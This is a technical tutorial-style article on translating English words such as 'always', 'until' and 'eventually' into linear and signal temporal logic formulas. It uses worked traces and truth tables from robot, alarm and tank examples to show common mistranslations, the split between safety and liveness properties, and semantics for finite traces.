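# Translating "always", "until" and "eventually" into temporal-logic safety specifications

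## Linear temporal logic and what a translation has to get right

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system has to behave over time. Its formulas combine basic statements about the system, such as "the door is open", with operators that correspond roughly to the English words "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Engineers give these formulas to software that plans a robot's movements or checks a program's behaviour. People mostly think of requirements in English, so a person or, increasingly, a language model first has to translate them into LTL, and the resulting formula can be grammatical but state the wrong requirement.

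The factory robot rule "The arm must stay locked until the cell is clear" has two plausible translations, `locked U clear` and `locked W clear`, where U stands for "strong until" and W for "weak until". Under both formulas, the arm may not unlock before the cell has become clear, but `locked U clear` also requires that the cell eventually become clear. If a worker never leaves the cell and the arm stays locked forever, the run satisfies `locked W clear` but violates `locked U clear`. The English rule could mean either, though weak until looks like the better guess here, since the arm cannot make the worker leave.

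### States, traces and truth conditions

LTL treats a run of a system as a sequence of states. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false in each state. The factory rule needs two, locked ("the arm is locked") and clear ("nobody is in the cell"). One can write a state as the set of propositions true in it. For example, {locked} is the state where the arm is locked and somebody is in the cell, and { } is the state where somebody is in the cell and the arm is free to move.

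A trace is the sequence of states in one run. Standard LTL works with infinite traces, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, fit a run that ends into this scheme by repeating its last state forever. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how people understand LTL, used a handy format for their test questions: four states, then a fifth that repeats without end. Three traces in that format are enough to try out every operator:

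- A = {locked} {locked} {locked} {clear} {clear} …
- B = {locked} {locked} {locked} {locked} {locked} …
- C = {locked} { } { } {clear} {clear} …

Let T be a trace with states T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and let T≫k be T without its first k states. The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", p is an atomic proposition, and φ and ψ are any formulas.

- T ⊨ p if p is true in T₀.
- T ⊨ X φ ("next") if T≫1 ⊨ φ.
- T ⊨ G φ ("always") if T≫k ⊨ φ for every k ≥ 0.
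- T ⊨ F φ ("eventually") if T≫k ⊨ φ for some k ≥ 0.
- T ⊨ φ U ψ ("strong until") if there is some k ≥ 0 such that T≫k ⊨ ψ and, for every j < k, T≫j ⊨ φ.

The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) keep their ordinary meaning. Two further operators are abbreviations:

- φ W ψ ("weak until") is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.
- φ R ψ ("release") is short for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ): ψ must hold up to and including the first state in which φ holds, or forever if φ never does.

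Applied to the three traces, the definitions give these results:

| Formula | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `G locked` | false | true | false |
| `F clear` | true | false | true |
| `X locked` | true | true | false |
| `locked U clear` | true | false | false |
| `locked W clear` | true | true | false |
| `clear R locked` | false | true | false |

`G locked` fails on A because the arm is unlocked from T₃ on, and `F clear` holds there because the cell is clear in T₃. `X locked` depends only on T₁, so it fails only on C, where the arm is unlocked in that state. `locked U clear` holds on A with k = 3, since the cell is clear in T₃ and the arm is locked in T₀, T₁ and T₂. It fails on C because the arm is already unlocked in T₁ and the cell doesn't become clear until T₃. It fails on B because the cell never becomes clear, so no k works. B is therefore a distinguishing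 trace for the two until-formulas, since it satisfies one and violates the other. `clear R locked` fails on A because it requires the arm to stay locked through the first state in which the cell is clear, and the arm unlocks in that state. This small difference could matter on a real machine.

By the first line of the definitions, a proposition with no operator in front is a claim about T₀ only, so the formula `locked` is true on all three traces. Operators can be nested because G, F and U apply to remainders of the trace, not to single states. Greenman and colleagues describe a panel on which a red and a green light alternate forever. That trace satisfies `G F red`, because every remainder contains a red state, but violates `F G red`, because no remainder is red throughout. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use `G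 F` for a robot that must keep revisiting a place and `F G` for one that must settle into a condition and stay in it.

A robot moves continuously, so someone also has to decide what counts as one state. Tumova and colleagues label each physical position with the set of propositions true there and start a new state whenever that set changes. They mention the alternative of reading the propositions at fixed time intervals. The choice changes the meaning of X. One of their requirements is that a robot go to the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen, written as `G (kitchen → X room)`. If states change only when the propositions do, the formula matches the requirement. If the software takes ten readings a second, a robot that spends one second in the kitchen violates the formula, because it is still in the kitchen at the next reading.

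### Safety and liveness

The difference between weak and strong until is an instance of a more general division. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, so that every LTL formula picks out a property, namely the set of traces that satisfy it. Informally, a safety property forbids something bad, and a liveness property demands that something good happen eventually. Their formal versions are:

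- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole trace in P.

In *Liveness*, Lamport describes safety in more practical terms, saying that if an execution violates a safety property, one can tell by looking at a finite portion of it. This technical sense of "safety" differs from the everyday one. For example, "the alarm must eventually sound" protects people, but it is a liveness property.

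`G p` is a safety property because any trace that violates it contains a state where p is false, and no later state can undo the violation. `F p` is a liveness property because any finite prefix of a trace can be extended with a state where p is true.

Weak until, `p W q`, is a safety property. Suppose a trace violates it. Then `G p` is false, so there is a first state without p; call it Tₖ. No state from T₀ through Tₖ satisfies q, because p held in every state before Tₖ and an occurrence of q by then would have made `p U q` true. The violation is therefore visible in the first k + 1 states, and a later q cannot repair it.

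Strong until adds a demand for the end event:

p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q

If `p U q` holds, then `p W q` holds, since `p U q` is one of the two ways to satisfy it. `F q` also holds, since `p U q` requires q to hold eventually. Conversely, suppose that `p W q` and `F q` both hold. Then either `p U q` holds or p holds forever. If p holds forever, q holds in some state by `F q`, and p holds in every state before it, so `p U q` holds.

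The mixture is neither a safety nor a liveness property. It is not a safety property because trace B violates `locked U clear`, yet no finite prefix of B shows the violation, since the cell could still become clear in the next state. It is not a liveness property because, in trace C, no continuation after {locked} { } can satisfy the formula. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they prove that every property is such an intersection. Their proof takes the smallest safety property that contains the given one. For `p U q`, with p and q independent, that is `p W q`.

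A system can satisfy some safety properties by doing nothing useful. Lamport's example is the rule that two processes may never be in their critical sections (code that only one process may execute at a time) simultaneously. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies this rule trivially. An arm that never unlocks satisfies `locked W clear` in the same way, so a specification for a useful robot normally needs at least one F ("eventually").

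### Where LTL came from and what engineers do with a formula

The use of temporal logic on programs goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). Computer scientists had mostly judged a program by the result it delivers on halting. That standard does not fit an operating system, which has to keep answering requests and does not normally halt. Pnueli reduced correctness to two notions: invariance, where a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where one situation is always guaranteed to be followed by another. In current notation, these are `G p` and `G (p → F q)`. He set aside how soon the response comes. Later languages such as signal temporal logic (STL) specify this by attaching a time interval to the operators.

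Hardware companies were the first to adopt the idea on a large scale. *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, by Eisner and Fisman, traces the path from a standards committee that began work in 1998 to PSL and SVA, two industrial specification languages with LTL at their core. Pnueli had already listed robot-driving programs among the systems his framework covers, and roboticists later used LTL for planning as well as checking. A classical planner receives a goal that describes the final state. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to bring a book to a sofa. A description of the final state cannot require the robot to avoid a certain region on the way. An LTL formula can express this requirement, and software can construct a plan from the formula.

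Planning, synthesis, model checking and runtime monitoring use the formula differently. In planning, software searches a model of the robot and its surroundings for a path whose trace satisfies the formula. Synthesis against a changing environment is harder because the controller must satisfy the formula whatever the people and objects around it do. A model checker searches the traces a finished design can produce for one that violates the formula, and gives it to the engineer as a counterexample. If none exists, the design is correct with respect to the formula. A runtime monitor reads a running system's states one by one and raises an alarm when no continuation could satisfy the formula. It can catch every violation of `G locked`, a safety property, but none of `F clear`, a liveness property.

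All of these tools compare behaviour with a formula and have no access to what the writer of the English sentence wanted. Greenman and colleagues conclude that there are "no safeguards" against a property its author misunderstands, because the tool checks or generates the stated behaviour whether or not anyone wanted it. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) finds the same weakness at the front end of language-driven robots, where a mistranslated instruction leaves the planner optimising for the wrong task.

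A formula that is too weak is somewhat more dangerous than one that is too strong, because the error is harder to notice. If a formula is too strong, a model checker tends to return a counterexample that looks harmless to the engineer, who may then suspect the formula. If it is too weak, the check passes, and few people investigate a pass. Some automatic checks can help, such as vacuity checks, which look for formulas that are true for a trivial reason. But Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong, and that a design and a formula may contain the same error, in which case the model checker won't find a counterexample.

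### Three causes of a wrong formula

Sometimes a translation is wrong because the English sentence has several readings and the translator picks one the writer did not intend. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses this problem and warns that a translation which ignores it may miss the intended requirement. The ambiguity can come from a single word. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula for a sentence containing "Blue will turn on" and expected `F blue`, which is true if the blue light is already on. Some participants wrote `¬blue ∧ F blue`, reasoning that a light can only turn on if it was off before. The researchers labelled this answer a reasonable variant. Ambiguity can also come from the grammar. In "keep the gate shut and the lamp lit until the guard returns", the until-clause may cover both conditions or only the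 lamp.

A translator may instead have the right reading in mind but misunderstand the operator. Someone who believes that U does not require its second event to happen will write `locked U clear` for the weak reading of the factory rule, and will repeat the error in similar rules. Greenman and colleagues borrow a distinction from educational psychology between mistakes, which are errors of any origin, and misconceptions, which are mistaken ideas that lie behind errors.

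Some errors are slips, and the tutorial by Tumova and colleagues appears to contain one. Their example robot must avoid a floor coated with epoxy, but the printed formula has `¬G epoxy` where the sentence calls for `G ¬epoxy`. The printed version requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at least once. On the trace {kitchen} {epoxy} {kitchen} {kitchen} {kitchen} …, the robot drives across the epoxy, yet the trace satisfies `¬G epoxy`. The tutorial defines G correctly just before the example, so a misunderstanding of the operator is very unlikely.

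The cause of an error matters because different causes need different remedies. Asking the writer what a sentence means clears up an ambiguity but doesn't correct a misconception. Rereading the formula will catch a slip, but not an error that the reviewer shares. The formula alone is rarely enough to identify the cause. An ambiguous sentence, a misconception or a slip could each lead someone to write `locked U clear` where weak until was wanted. Greenman and colleagues therefore had 11 students explain their reasoning aloud while they answered. Even a correct answer can hide a misconception. The researchers cite the formula `(x U y) ∧ F y`, which is equivalent to `x U y`. The redundant `F y` suggests that whoever wrote it took U for weak until.

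## "Always", "never" and "whenever": where the G operator belongs

G covers every state of a trace, from T₀ onwards without end, but the English word "always" rarely covers that much. Members of a cycling club understand the rule "Always wear a helmet" to apply only while riding, so the intended translation is `G (riding → helmet)`, not the word-for-word `G helmet`. A cyclist who takes the helmet off at home produces the trace {riding, helmet} { } { } { } …, which violates `G helmet` but satisfies `G (riding → helmet)`. "Never" works the same way, with `G ¬` in place of `G`. "Never use the lift" on a fire notice means `G (fire → ¬lift)`, not `G ¬lift`.

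The opposite also happens. Many requirements contain no temporal word at all and still need a G.

### Which occasions "always" covers

Linguists group "always", "usually" and "never" as adverbs of quantification because they specify on how many occasions a sentence is true. *Adverbs of quantification* (2011), the online edition of a 1975 essay by David Lewis, argues that reading "always" as "at all times" is too simple. One of Lewis's examples, "The fog usually lifts before noon here", is true if the fog lifts before noon on most days, and it is hard to see what it would mean for the sentence to be true at a single moment. LTL evaluates an atomic proposition in a single state, so a translator has to express a day-long occasion as a condition that can be checked in one state. The formula `G (noon → ¬fog)` comes close to "The fog always lifts before noon".

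Often no word in the sentence names the occasions that "always" ranges over. Partee, in *Quantificational Domains and Recursive Contexts*, calls the implicit narrowing of "always" heavily context-dependent. Beaver and Clark (2002), in *"Always" and "Only"*, give the example "Mary always managed to complete her exams", which means that she completed her exams whenever she took them. In another of their examples, one sentence describes Sandy's trips to town every Friday, and the "always" in the next sentence ranges over those trips. They conclude that "always" ranges over whatever set of events the context has made salient.

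A requirement can lose its restriction when somebody copies it out of its paragraph. For example, a specification might say, "The robot welds the frame at station 3. The guard must always be down." The second sentence may well mean `G (welding → guard)` in this context, but on its own it looks like `G guard`.

Stress can also change what an "always" sentence means, and written requirements don't show it. Beaver and Clark discuss "Sandy always feeds Fido Nutrapup". With stress on "Fido", it means that any Nutrapup Sandy feeds goes to Fido, and with stress on "Nutrapup", it means that anything she feeds Fido is Nutrapup. A robot rule such as "The robot always delivers samples to the lab" has the same two readings, `G (sample → lab)` and `G (lab → sample)`, where sample means "the robot is handing over a sample" and lab means "the robot is handing something over at the lab". If the robot also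 brings the lab its mail, the trace {lab} {sample, lab} { } { } … satisfies `G (sample → lab)` and violates `G (lab → sample)`.

If the context doesn't specify when a requirement applies, the unrestricted formula is usually the safer first draft. `G guard` implies `G (welding → guard)`, so an engineer who writes it by mistake has made the specification too strict, and the error will show up when the planner can't find a way to load the frame with the guard down. If the guard should be down whenever anybody is in the cell, and the engineer writes `G (welding → guard)`, the specification is too weak, and nothing fails until someone enters the cell between welds.

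### A G that no English word supplies

"The robot must not enter the lab" contains "not" but no "always", so the word-for-word translation is `¬lab`, which constrains only the first state, T₀. The trace { } {lab} {lab} {lab} …, in which the robot enters the lab in the second state and stays there, satisfies this formula. The correct formula is `G ¬lab`, which constrains every state.

Strictly speaking, "enter" describes a change, and a robot that starts in the lab has not entered it. `G (¬lab → X ¬lab)` expresses this narrower reading. It holds on {lab} { } { } { } …, where `G ¬lab` fails. If the lab is off limits because of contamination, `G ¬lab` is the right formula.

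Rules about documents can also need an explicit "always". *Defining and executing temporal constraints for evaluating engineering artifact compliance* (2023) adds temporal operators to OCL, a language in which engineers write constraints on their models and records. Its example is the rule that a bug report must have an assignee at all times. A standard OCL constraint checks only the current state, so a report that had no assignee for a month passes if it has one today. Putting the constraint inside the "always" operator extends the check to the report's whole lifetime.

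*Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, Specification Patterns' catalogue of ready-made formulas, avoids the problem of a bare `¬P` by making the user choose a scope. "P is false" becomes `G ¬P` with the scope "globally" and `G (Q → G ¬P)` with the scope "after Q".

In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (2025), Gordon gives a linguistic explanation for the missing G. A habitual sentence describes something that recurs, and English often uses the same words for a single occurrence. Gordon's example, "The door will open when you approach", can be about every approach or one particular visit. The habitual reading is roughly `G (approach → open)`. If the sentence is about the next approach only, `¬approach W (approach ∧ open)` fits better. The trace {approach, open} { } {approach} { } { } …, on which the door opens the first time and stays shut the second, satisfies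 only the second formula.

Gordon checked whether a known linguistic effect could have led to each wrong formula that Greenman and colleagues had collected from researchers and from their last group of students. Such an effect could account for 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25, and the most common was confusion between habitual and one-off readings. The participants had translated sentences that Greenman and colleagues had already reworded for clarity. The evidence is still indirect. Gordon alone labelled the answers, and concedes that the data cannot rule out random slips.

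Even "whenever" doesn't guarantee that people write the G. One sentence in the study used "whenever" to describe a blinking red light: each time the light is on, it has to go off for one state and then come back on. A participant wrote

red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)

with no G in front. If the light is off in T₀, this formula is true whatever happens later, so the trace { } {red} {red} {red} … satisfies it. "Whenever" can in fact introduce a single occasion at an unknown time, as in Gordon's "Whenever Tom commits that fix I must merge", but a rule about a blinking light is hardly meant that way.

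Even with the G in place, "whenever" doesn't specify when the consequence must hold. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) distinguishes three possibilities: at the same time as the condition, immediately afterwards, or at some indefinite later point. For "Whenever the alarm sounds, the doors are open", the first two give `G (alarm → open)` and `G (alarm → X open)`, and the third needs an F. The OCL extension has an "every time" operator that accepts either of the first two timings, `G (alarm → (open ∨ X open))`. This suits doors that may already be open or may take one state to react.

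### Once the alarm has sounded

A building's safety rules might include "Once the alarm has sounded, the doors must always be open". Here the sentence has an "always", and the difficulty is where to put it. Let a mean "the alarm is sounding" and d mean "the doors are open". Three formulas look plausible:

- `F a → G d`: if the alarm sounds at any time in the run, the doors are open throughout the run.
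- `G (a → d)`: the doors are open in every state in which the alarm is sounding.
- `G (a → G d)`: the doors are open from the moment the alarm sounds, and stay open for good.

Two traces are enough to tell them apart. In trace D, the doors are closed at first, open when the alarm sounds, and stay open. In trace E, the doors are open while the alarm sounds and close as soon as it stops.

- D = { } {a, d} {d} {d} {d} …
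- E = {d} {a, d} { } { } { } …

| Formula | Trace D | Trace E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `F a → G d` | false | false |
| `G (a → d)` | true | true |
| `G (a → G d)` | true | false |

D separates `F a → G d` from each of the other two formulas, and E separates `G (a → d)` from `G (a → G d)`. The formula `F a → G d` implies `G (a → G d)`, because it requires the doors to be open in every state if the alarm ever sounds. `G (a → G d)` in turn implies `G (a → d)`.

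`F a → G d` means that if the alarm ever sounds, the doors must be open in every state, including those before the alarm, because both sides of the arrow apply to T₀. A door controller cannot predict whether the alarm will ever sound, so unless it can prevent the alarm, it has to keep the doors open from the start. The formula is an easy mistake to make because it follows the order of the English. Gordon attributes a similar mistake to narrative time. In a story, each clause moves time forward, so a reader takes "the doors must always be open" to apply from when the alarm sounds. Greenman and colleagues used a sentence that does seem to have this formula's meaning, "If x1 is ever true at some point, x2 must always be true", but few safety rules do.

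`G (a → d)` is the more dangerous error because it is too weak. The formula allows trace E, where the siren stops, perhaps because the fire has reached its cable, and the doors close while people may still be inside. Greenman and colleagues list this substitution, `G (x → y)` where they expected `G (x → G y)`, as an example of a missing G. Because the formula already starts with a G, someone quickly checking that "always" was translated would miss the error.

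The alarm rule should be read as `G (a → G d)`, which has the same form as the catalogue's formula for "P is true after Q". This may still be too strict in two ways. The doors must be open in the same state in which the alarm starts, so if the motors need one state to react, the rule should be `G (a → X G d)`. The doors must also stay open forever, even after a false alarm. If the building is to return to normal after an all-clear, an until must replace the inner G.

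All three formulas are safety properties in the technical sense, so knowing that a rule should be one doesn't help to choose between them.

### Again and again, or for good

English often leaves open whether a condition has to keep recurring (`G F p`) or has to hold for good from some point on (`F G p`). "The server must always recover" could mean either. A server that crashes and restarts without end produces the trace {up} { } {up} { } …, which satisfies `G F up`. The customer almost certainly wanted to exclude that trace. `F G up` does so, but it also excludes a server that restarts for updates every month forever. "In the long run, the queue must be empty" could likewise describe a queue that keeps emptying or one that stays empty.

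The choice between `G F p` and `F G p` usually depends on whether p may still fail after it has held for a long time. If it may, as with the monthly restart, the formula is `G F p`. Otherwise, it is `F G p`. `F G p` is the stronger formula, because if p holds in every state from some point on, there is always a later state in which p holds.

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, place both formulas on a scale between "always" and "never":

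| How often p holds | Strongest formula satisfied |
| --- | --- |
| In every state | `G p` |
| In all but finitely many states | `F G p` |
| Infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often | `G F p` |
| In finitely many states, at least one | `F p` |
| In no state | none of these |

In a specification such as `G p → G q`, p is an assumption about the environment and q is what the system guarantees in return. In ordinary LTL, a single state without p makes the whole implication true, and the system may then do anything. A version of LTL with five truth values instead of two addresses this weakness by grading violations. A run that breaks `G p` but satisfies `F G p` counts as a smaller violation than one that satisfies only `G F p`, and a small violation of the assumption permits at most a small violation of the guarantee. This may be closer to what engineers mean when they write "always"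 about the weather or human behaviour.

`F G red` allows the light to flicker before it stays red, so { } {red} { } {red} {red} … satisfies it. Some of Greenman's participants thought that the first red state had to begin the permanent red stretch. "The light will come on and stay on" does suggest a single switch, but the formula for that is `¬red U G red`.

On a finite trace, `G F p` and `F G p` are equivalent, because each holds exactly when p holds in the last state. `G F p` requires p there because no later state could supply it, and `F G p` needs only the last state because that state alone counts as a stretch that runs to the end. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) points out that formulas built with `F G` can be equivalent on finite traces without being equivalent on infinite ones. Tests on recorded runs therefore can't reveal that somebody wrote the two operators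 in the wrong order if the tool treats those runs as finite.

### "Always", with exceptions

Suppose that the pressure in a tank must always stay below a limit, except that it may exceed the limit for up to two steps. Let h mean "the pressure is above the limit". `G ¬h` forbids even a single high state, so it is too strong. What the rule forbids is three high states in a row:

G ¬(h ∧ X h ∧ X X h)

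The G has to stay outside the negation and cover the whole pattern. Without it, the formula checks only T₀, T₁ and T₂.

Two other plausible attempts fail. `G (h → X X ¬h)` requires the pressure to be low two steps after any high state. This forbids three high states in a row, but it also rejects {h} { } {h} { } …, where the pressure is never high for more than one step at a time. `F G ¬h` allows exceptions but doesn't limit their length. It accepts a run that starts with a thousand high states and then stays low, but rejects one where the pressure is high for a single step every hour forever.

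The English has another ambiguity, since "for two steps" could also be a limit on the total. An engineer might even allow two excursions of any length, for instance for two planned tests. These three tolerances need different formulas:

- At most two high states in a row: `G ¬(h ∧ X h ∧ X X h)`
- At most two high states in the whole run: `¬F (h ∧ X F (h ∧ X F h))`
- At most two excursions: `¬h W (h W (¬h W (h W G ¬h)))`

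The formula for excursions comes from Specification Patterns, which lists it for a condition that may begin at most twice.

| Trace | Two in a row | Two in total | Two excursions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {h} {h} {h} { } { } … | false | false | true |
| {h} { } {h} { } {h} { } { } … | true | false | false |
| {h} {h} { } {h} { } { } … | true | false | true |

The length of a step also depends on how the software divides a run into states. If a new state starts only when a proposition changes, an hour above the limit can be a single state, so the formula that forbids two such states in a row permits it.

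A tolerance can go wrong even with regular readings. In *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) retell a case in which pumps had to shut off if the water level in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The phrase could refer to the mean, median, root mean square or minimum level over those seconds. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had a choice, and so, at first, did Berry and colleagues. But the tank had large, rapid waves. Each trough briefly took the level below 100 meters and restarted the count, so the water could become dangerously high without triggering the shut-off.

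The pressure rule has the same weakness. A run that repeats {h} {h} { } forever never has three high states in a row, yet the pressure is above the limit two thirds of the time. One remedy is to require a recovery period after each excursion. Adding

G ((h ∧ X ¬h) → (X X ¬h ∧ X X X ¬h))

forces the pressure to stay low for at least three states each time it comes down. For the water tank even this would be the wrong kind of fix, because Berry and colleagues think the root mean square was the reading that the rule needed. A proposition that records only whether the level is above the line at one instant cannot express it. The engineers would have to compute the root mean square outside the formula and define a new proposition, such as "the root mean square over the last four seconds is above 100 metres", to which the temporal operators can then apply.

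## "Eventually" and the deadlines that English leaves unstated

The rule for the water tank included a specific time, four seconds. Many requirements include only that something "will" happen or must happen "eventually", and the usual translation is `F p`, which only requires p to hold now or later. "The parcel will eventually arrive" also suggests that the parcel isn't here yet and that it will come within days or weeks, and `F` expresses neither.

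### Already true, still to come, or newly true

LTL counts the present as part of the future. `F p` is true whenever p holds in T₀, so a robot that starts at its charger, leaves and never returns satisfies `F charger`. If the requirement is about a later moment, the formula should be `X F charger`, which ignores T₀. Greenman and colleagues used this pattern to translate "x1 holds after one or more steps", which states the delay explicitly.

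The distinction between "now or later" and "strictly later" is easy to lose. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* translates a response at some indefinite point after its condition as `G (a → F b)`, although that formula also holds if b is true at the same moment as a. Some logics define "eventually" to exclude the present, including the extension of LTL with time limits that Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2019) study in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*. An engineer who copies a formula from one tool to another should check which definition each tool uses.

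"Blue will turn on" also leaves unclear whether the light must be off first. Some of Greenman's participants translated it as `¬blue ∧ F blue` instead of `F blue`. In the round with 57 students, 18 of the 285 translations into LTL fitted a reasonable reading that the researchers hadn't intended. The researchers then reworded some of the questions, and in the next round only 1 of 58 translations fitted such a reading. The rewording probably helped, but the participants had also changed from students to researchers.

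At least four formulas are worth considering for "Blue will turn on":

| Trace | `F blue` | `X F blue` | `F (¬blue ∧ X blue)` | `¬blue ∧ F blue` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {blue} { } { } { } … | true | false | false | false |
| {blue} {blue} {blue} {blue} … | true | true | false | false |
| {blue} { } {blue} {blue} … | true | true | true | false |
| { } {blue} {blue} {blue} … | true | true | true | true |

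Each formula implies the ones to its left. `F (¬blue ∧ X blue)` is closest to the verb "turn on", since it requires the light to switch from off to on at some point, whether it started on or off. The participants' version, `¬blue ∧ F blue`, also requires the light to be off in T₀.

Păun and Chechik, in *Events in Linear-Time Properties*, call the pattern `¬p ∧ X p` an up edge and `p ∧ X ¬p` a down edge. An edge is true in the last state before the change, which can lead to an error of one step. In their example, a robot that has put an object on a belt must not hold another one until a sensor at the end of the belt is true. The obvious translation is

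G ((hold ∧ X ¬hold) → (¬hold U sensor))

In the state where the down edge is true, however, the robot is still holding the first object. The until-formula can only be true there if the sensor is already true, so the robot could never put an object down unless the sensor happened to be on. The correct formula has an X in front of the until:

G ((hold ∧ X ¬hold) → X (¬hold U sensor))

*ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on translation from English, defines the same kind of event by looking back one sample. A "rise" occurs at sample k if the condition was false at sample k − 1 and is true at sample k. This definition places the event one step later than Păun and Chechik's does, so a deadline measured from the event also shifts one step later.

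Some engineering tools make the writer distinguish between a condition being true and becoming true. In test software from MathWorks, which makes the simulation program Simulink, a check can start "whenever" a condition is true or when it "becomes" true. *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* (2022) likewise uses a language with a separate construct for a signal that "shall become" greater than 0.

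### The first occurrence or any occurrence

Suppose that a hospital's courier robot has to take a blood sample to a ward, and that the sample must still be cold when the robot arrives. `F (ward ∧ cold)` looks right, but consider this trace:

{cold} {ward} { } {ward, cold} {ward, cold} …

The robot arrives with a warm sample, leaves, and comes back later with a cold one. The trace satisfies `F (ward ∧ cold)` because F accepts any state that fits, and the fourth state does. The hospital meant the first arrival, and the formula for that is

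¬ward U (ward ∧ cold)

The until rules out any earlier visit to the ward, so the trace violates it. If the robot doesn't have to make the trip at all, W should replace U. Some researchers in Greenman's study also wrote F as if it meant the first occurrence.

Sometimes any occurrence is enough. If a robot must eventually reach a door while the door is unlocked, it may try the door several times first, and `F (door ∧ unlocked)` is correct. The right formula depends on whether an earlier failed attempt would break the requirement.

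### Why F alone is a weak safety requirement

One requirement in *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* is that if the signal not_Eclipse equals 0, then the signal sun_currents "should eventually be equal to 0", presumably because a sun sensor should produce no current in the dark. If `eclipse` stands for not_Eclipse = 0 and `zero` for sun_currents = 0, the natural translation is `G (eclipse → F zero)`.

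If the current were still flowing a day after the eclipse began, an engineer would suspect a fault, but the log wouldn't violate `G (eclipse → F zero)`, because the next reading could be 0. The formula is a liveness property, so no finite log can violate it, however long.

A runtime monitor is therefore of no use here, even one that can confirm success as well as report failure, like those Ho and colleagues describe. It could confirm `F zero` alone as soon as the current reaches 0, but it can never give either verdict for `G (eclipse → F zero)`. Whatever has happened so far, the current might stay at 0 forever, which would satisfy the formula, or there might be another eclipse from which point the current never reaches 0, which would violate it.

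`F delivered` requires a delivery but sets no deadline for it. Software that computes one complete plan for this formula will include a delivery somewhere, however late. If the robot replans at every step, the planned delivery can stay ten steps ahead forever. Each plan satisfies `F delivered`, but the robot's actual trace contains no delivery and violates it, even though an observer could not identify a step at which the failure occurred.

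`F` is more useful for checking a design than for monitoring a running machine. A model checker can detect a violation of `F delivered` by finding a loop that the system could repeat forever without delivering the sample. But `F` sets no deadline, so a design that passes could still take a year to deliver it.

### Runs that end before the event

Logs and test runs end, but standard LTL is defined only for infinite traces. If a test stops after 60 seconds and the robot hasn't delivered its sample, somebody has to decide whether `F delivered` was violated. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* distinguishes weak, neutral and strong views of such a run. In the weak view, a formula holds if nothing has yet gone irreparably wrong. In the strong view, it holds only if the run so far already guarantees it. In the neutral view, it holds if the run satisfies it when treated as complete.

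Consider a run of only three states, {shut} {shut} {shut}, where shut means "the sample box is shut":

| Formula | Weak | Neutral | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `F delivered` | true | false | false |
| `G shut` | true | true | false |
| `shut U delivered` | true | false | false |
| `shut W delivered` | true | true | false |

`G shut` is false in the strong view because the box might have opened after the log stopped. If the box had opened in the second state, before any delivery, the three formulas about the box would be false in every view, since no continuation could repair the violation.

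The right view depends on why the run ended. If a time limit or a power cut stopped the test, the weak view is fairer, because the neutral view would fail the robot for a delivery it had no chance to make. If the robot finished its shift and switched itself off, the neutral view is better, because the weak view would pass a robot that never delivered anything. The strong view suits someone who wants proof of success from the log alone. Fisman and Kugler (2018), in *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths*, note that engineers have found such semantics useful for monitoring physical systems, and they extend the approach to other incomplete records, including paths with breaks.

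A tool can also show whether a result may still change. The constraint checker in *Defining and executing temporal constraints for evaluating engineering artifact compliance* distinguishes "temporarily" from "permanently" true or false. For example, its "every time" rule is temporarily true while its trigger hasn't occurred. Under this scheme, `F delivered` would be temporarily false until the delivery and permanently true afterwards. This seems more helpful to an engineer than "false" alone, which could mean that the robot has failed or that it is still on its way.

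When every run is supposed to end, as with a robot that carries out one mission at a time, engineers can use LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite traces that corresponds to the neutral view. `F delivered` means that delivery happens by the last state, and `shut U delivered` is false if the mission ends before delivery. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi warn that LTLf is less expressive than it might appear, and they propose a more expressive logic, LDLf, that requires essentially no extra computation.

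The last state of a finite trace has no next state, so `X open` and `X ¬open` are both false there. `G (alarm → X open)` is therefore violated whenever the alarm first sounds in the last state, even though the doors had no time to react. A weak version of X, which is true in the last state, avoids this. Alpern and Schneider's method of repeating the last state forever gives the same results as LTLf for formulas without X, but not for formulas with it. For example, if a run ends in {open}, the repetition makes `X open` true in the last state.

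### Putting a time limit on F

Ho and colleagues credit Koymans with introducing metric temporal logic (MTL) in 1990. Like signal temporal logic (STL), it attaches time intervals to the LTL operators. The basic statements of STL compare a measured quantity with a threshold, such as "the speed is below 0.01 metres per second". According to VALU3S's *Test oracle observation at runtime*, STL began as a language for runtime monitoring. Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *NL2TL*, a system that translates English into STL, define the timed operators like this:

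- `F[a,b] φ` is true at time t if φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b.
- `G[a,b] φ` is true at time t if φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b.
- `φ U[a,b] ψ` is true at time t if ψ is true at some time t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true at all times between t and t′.

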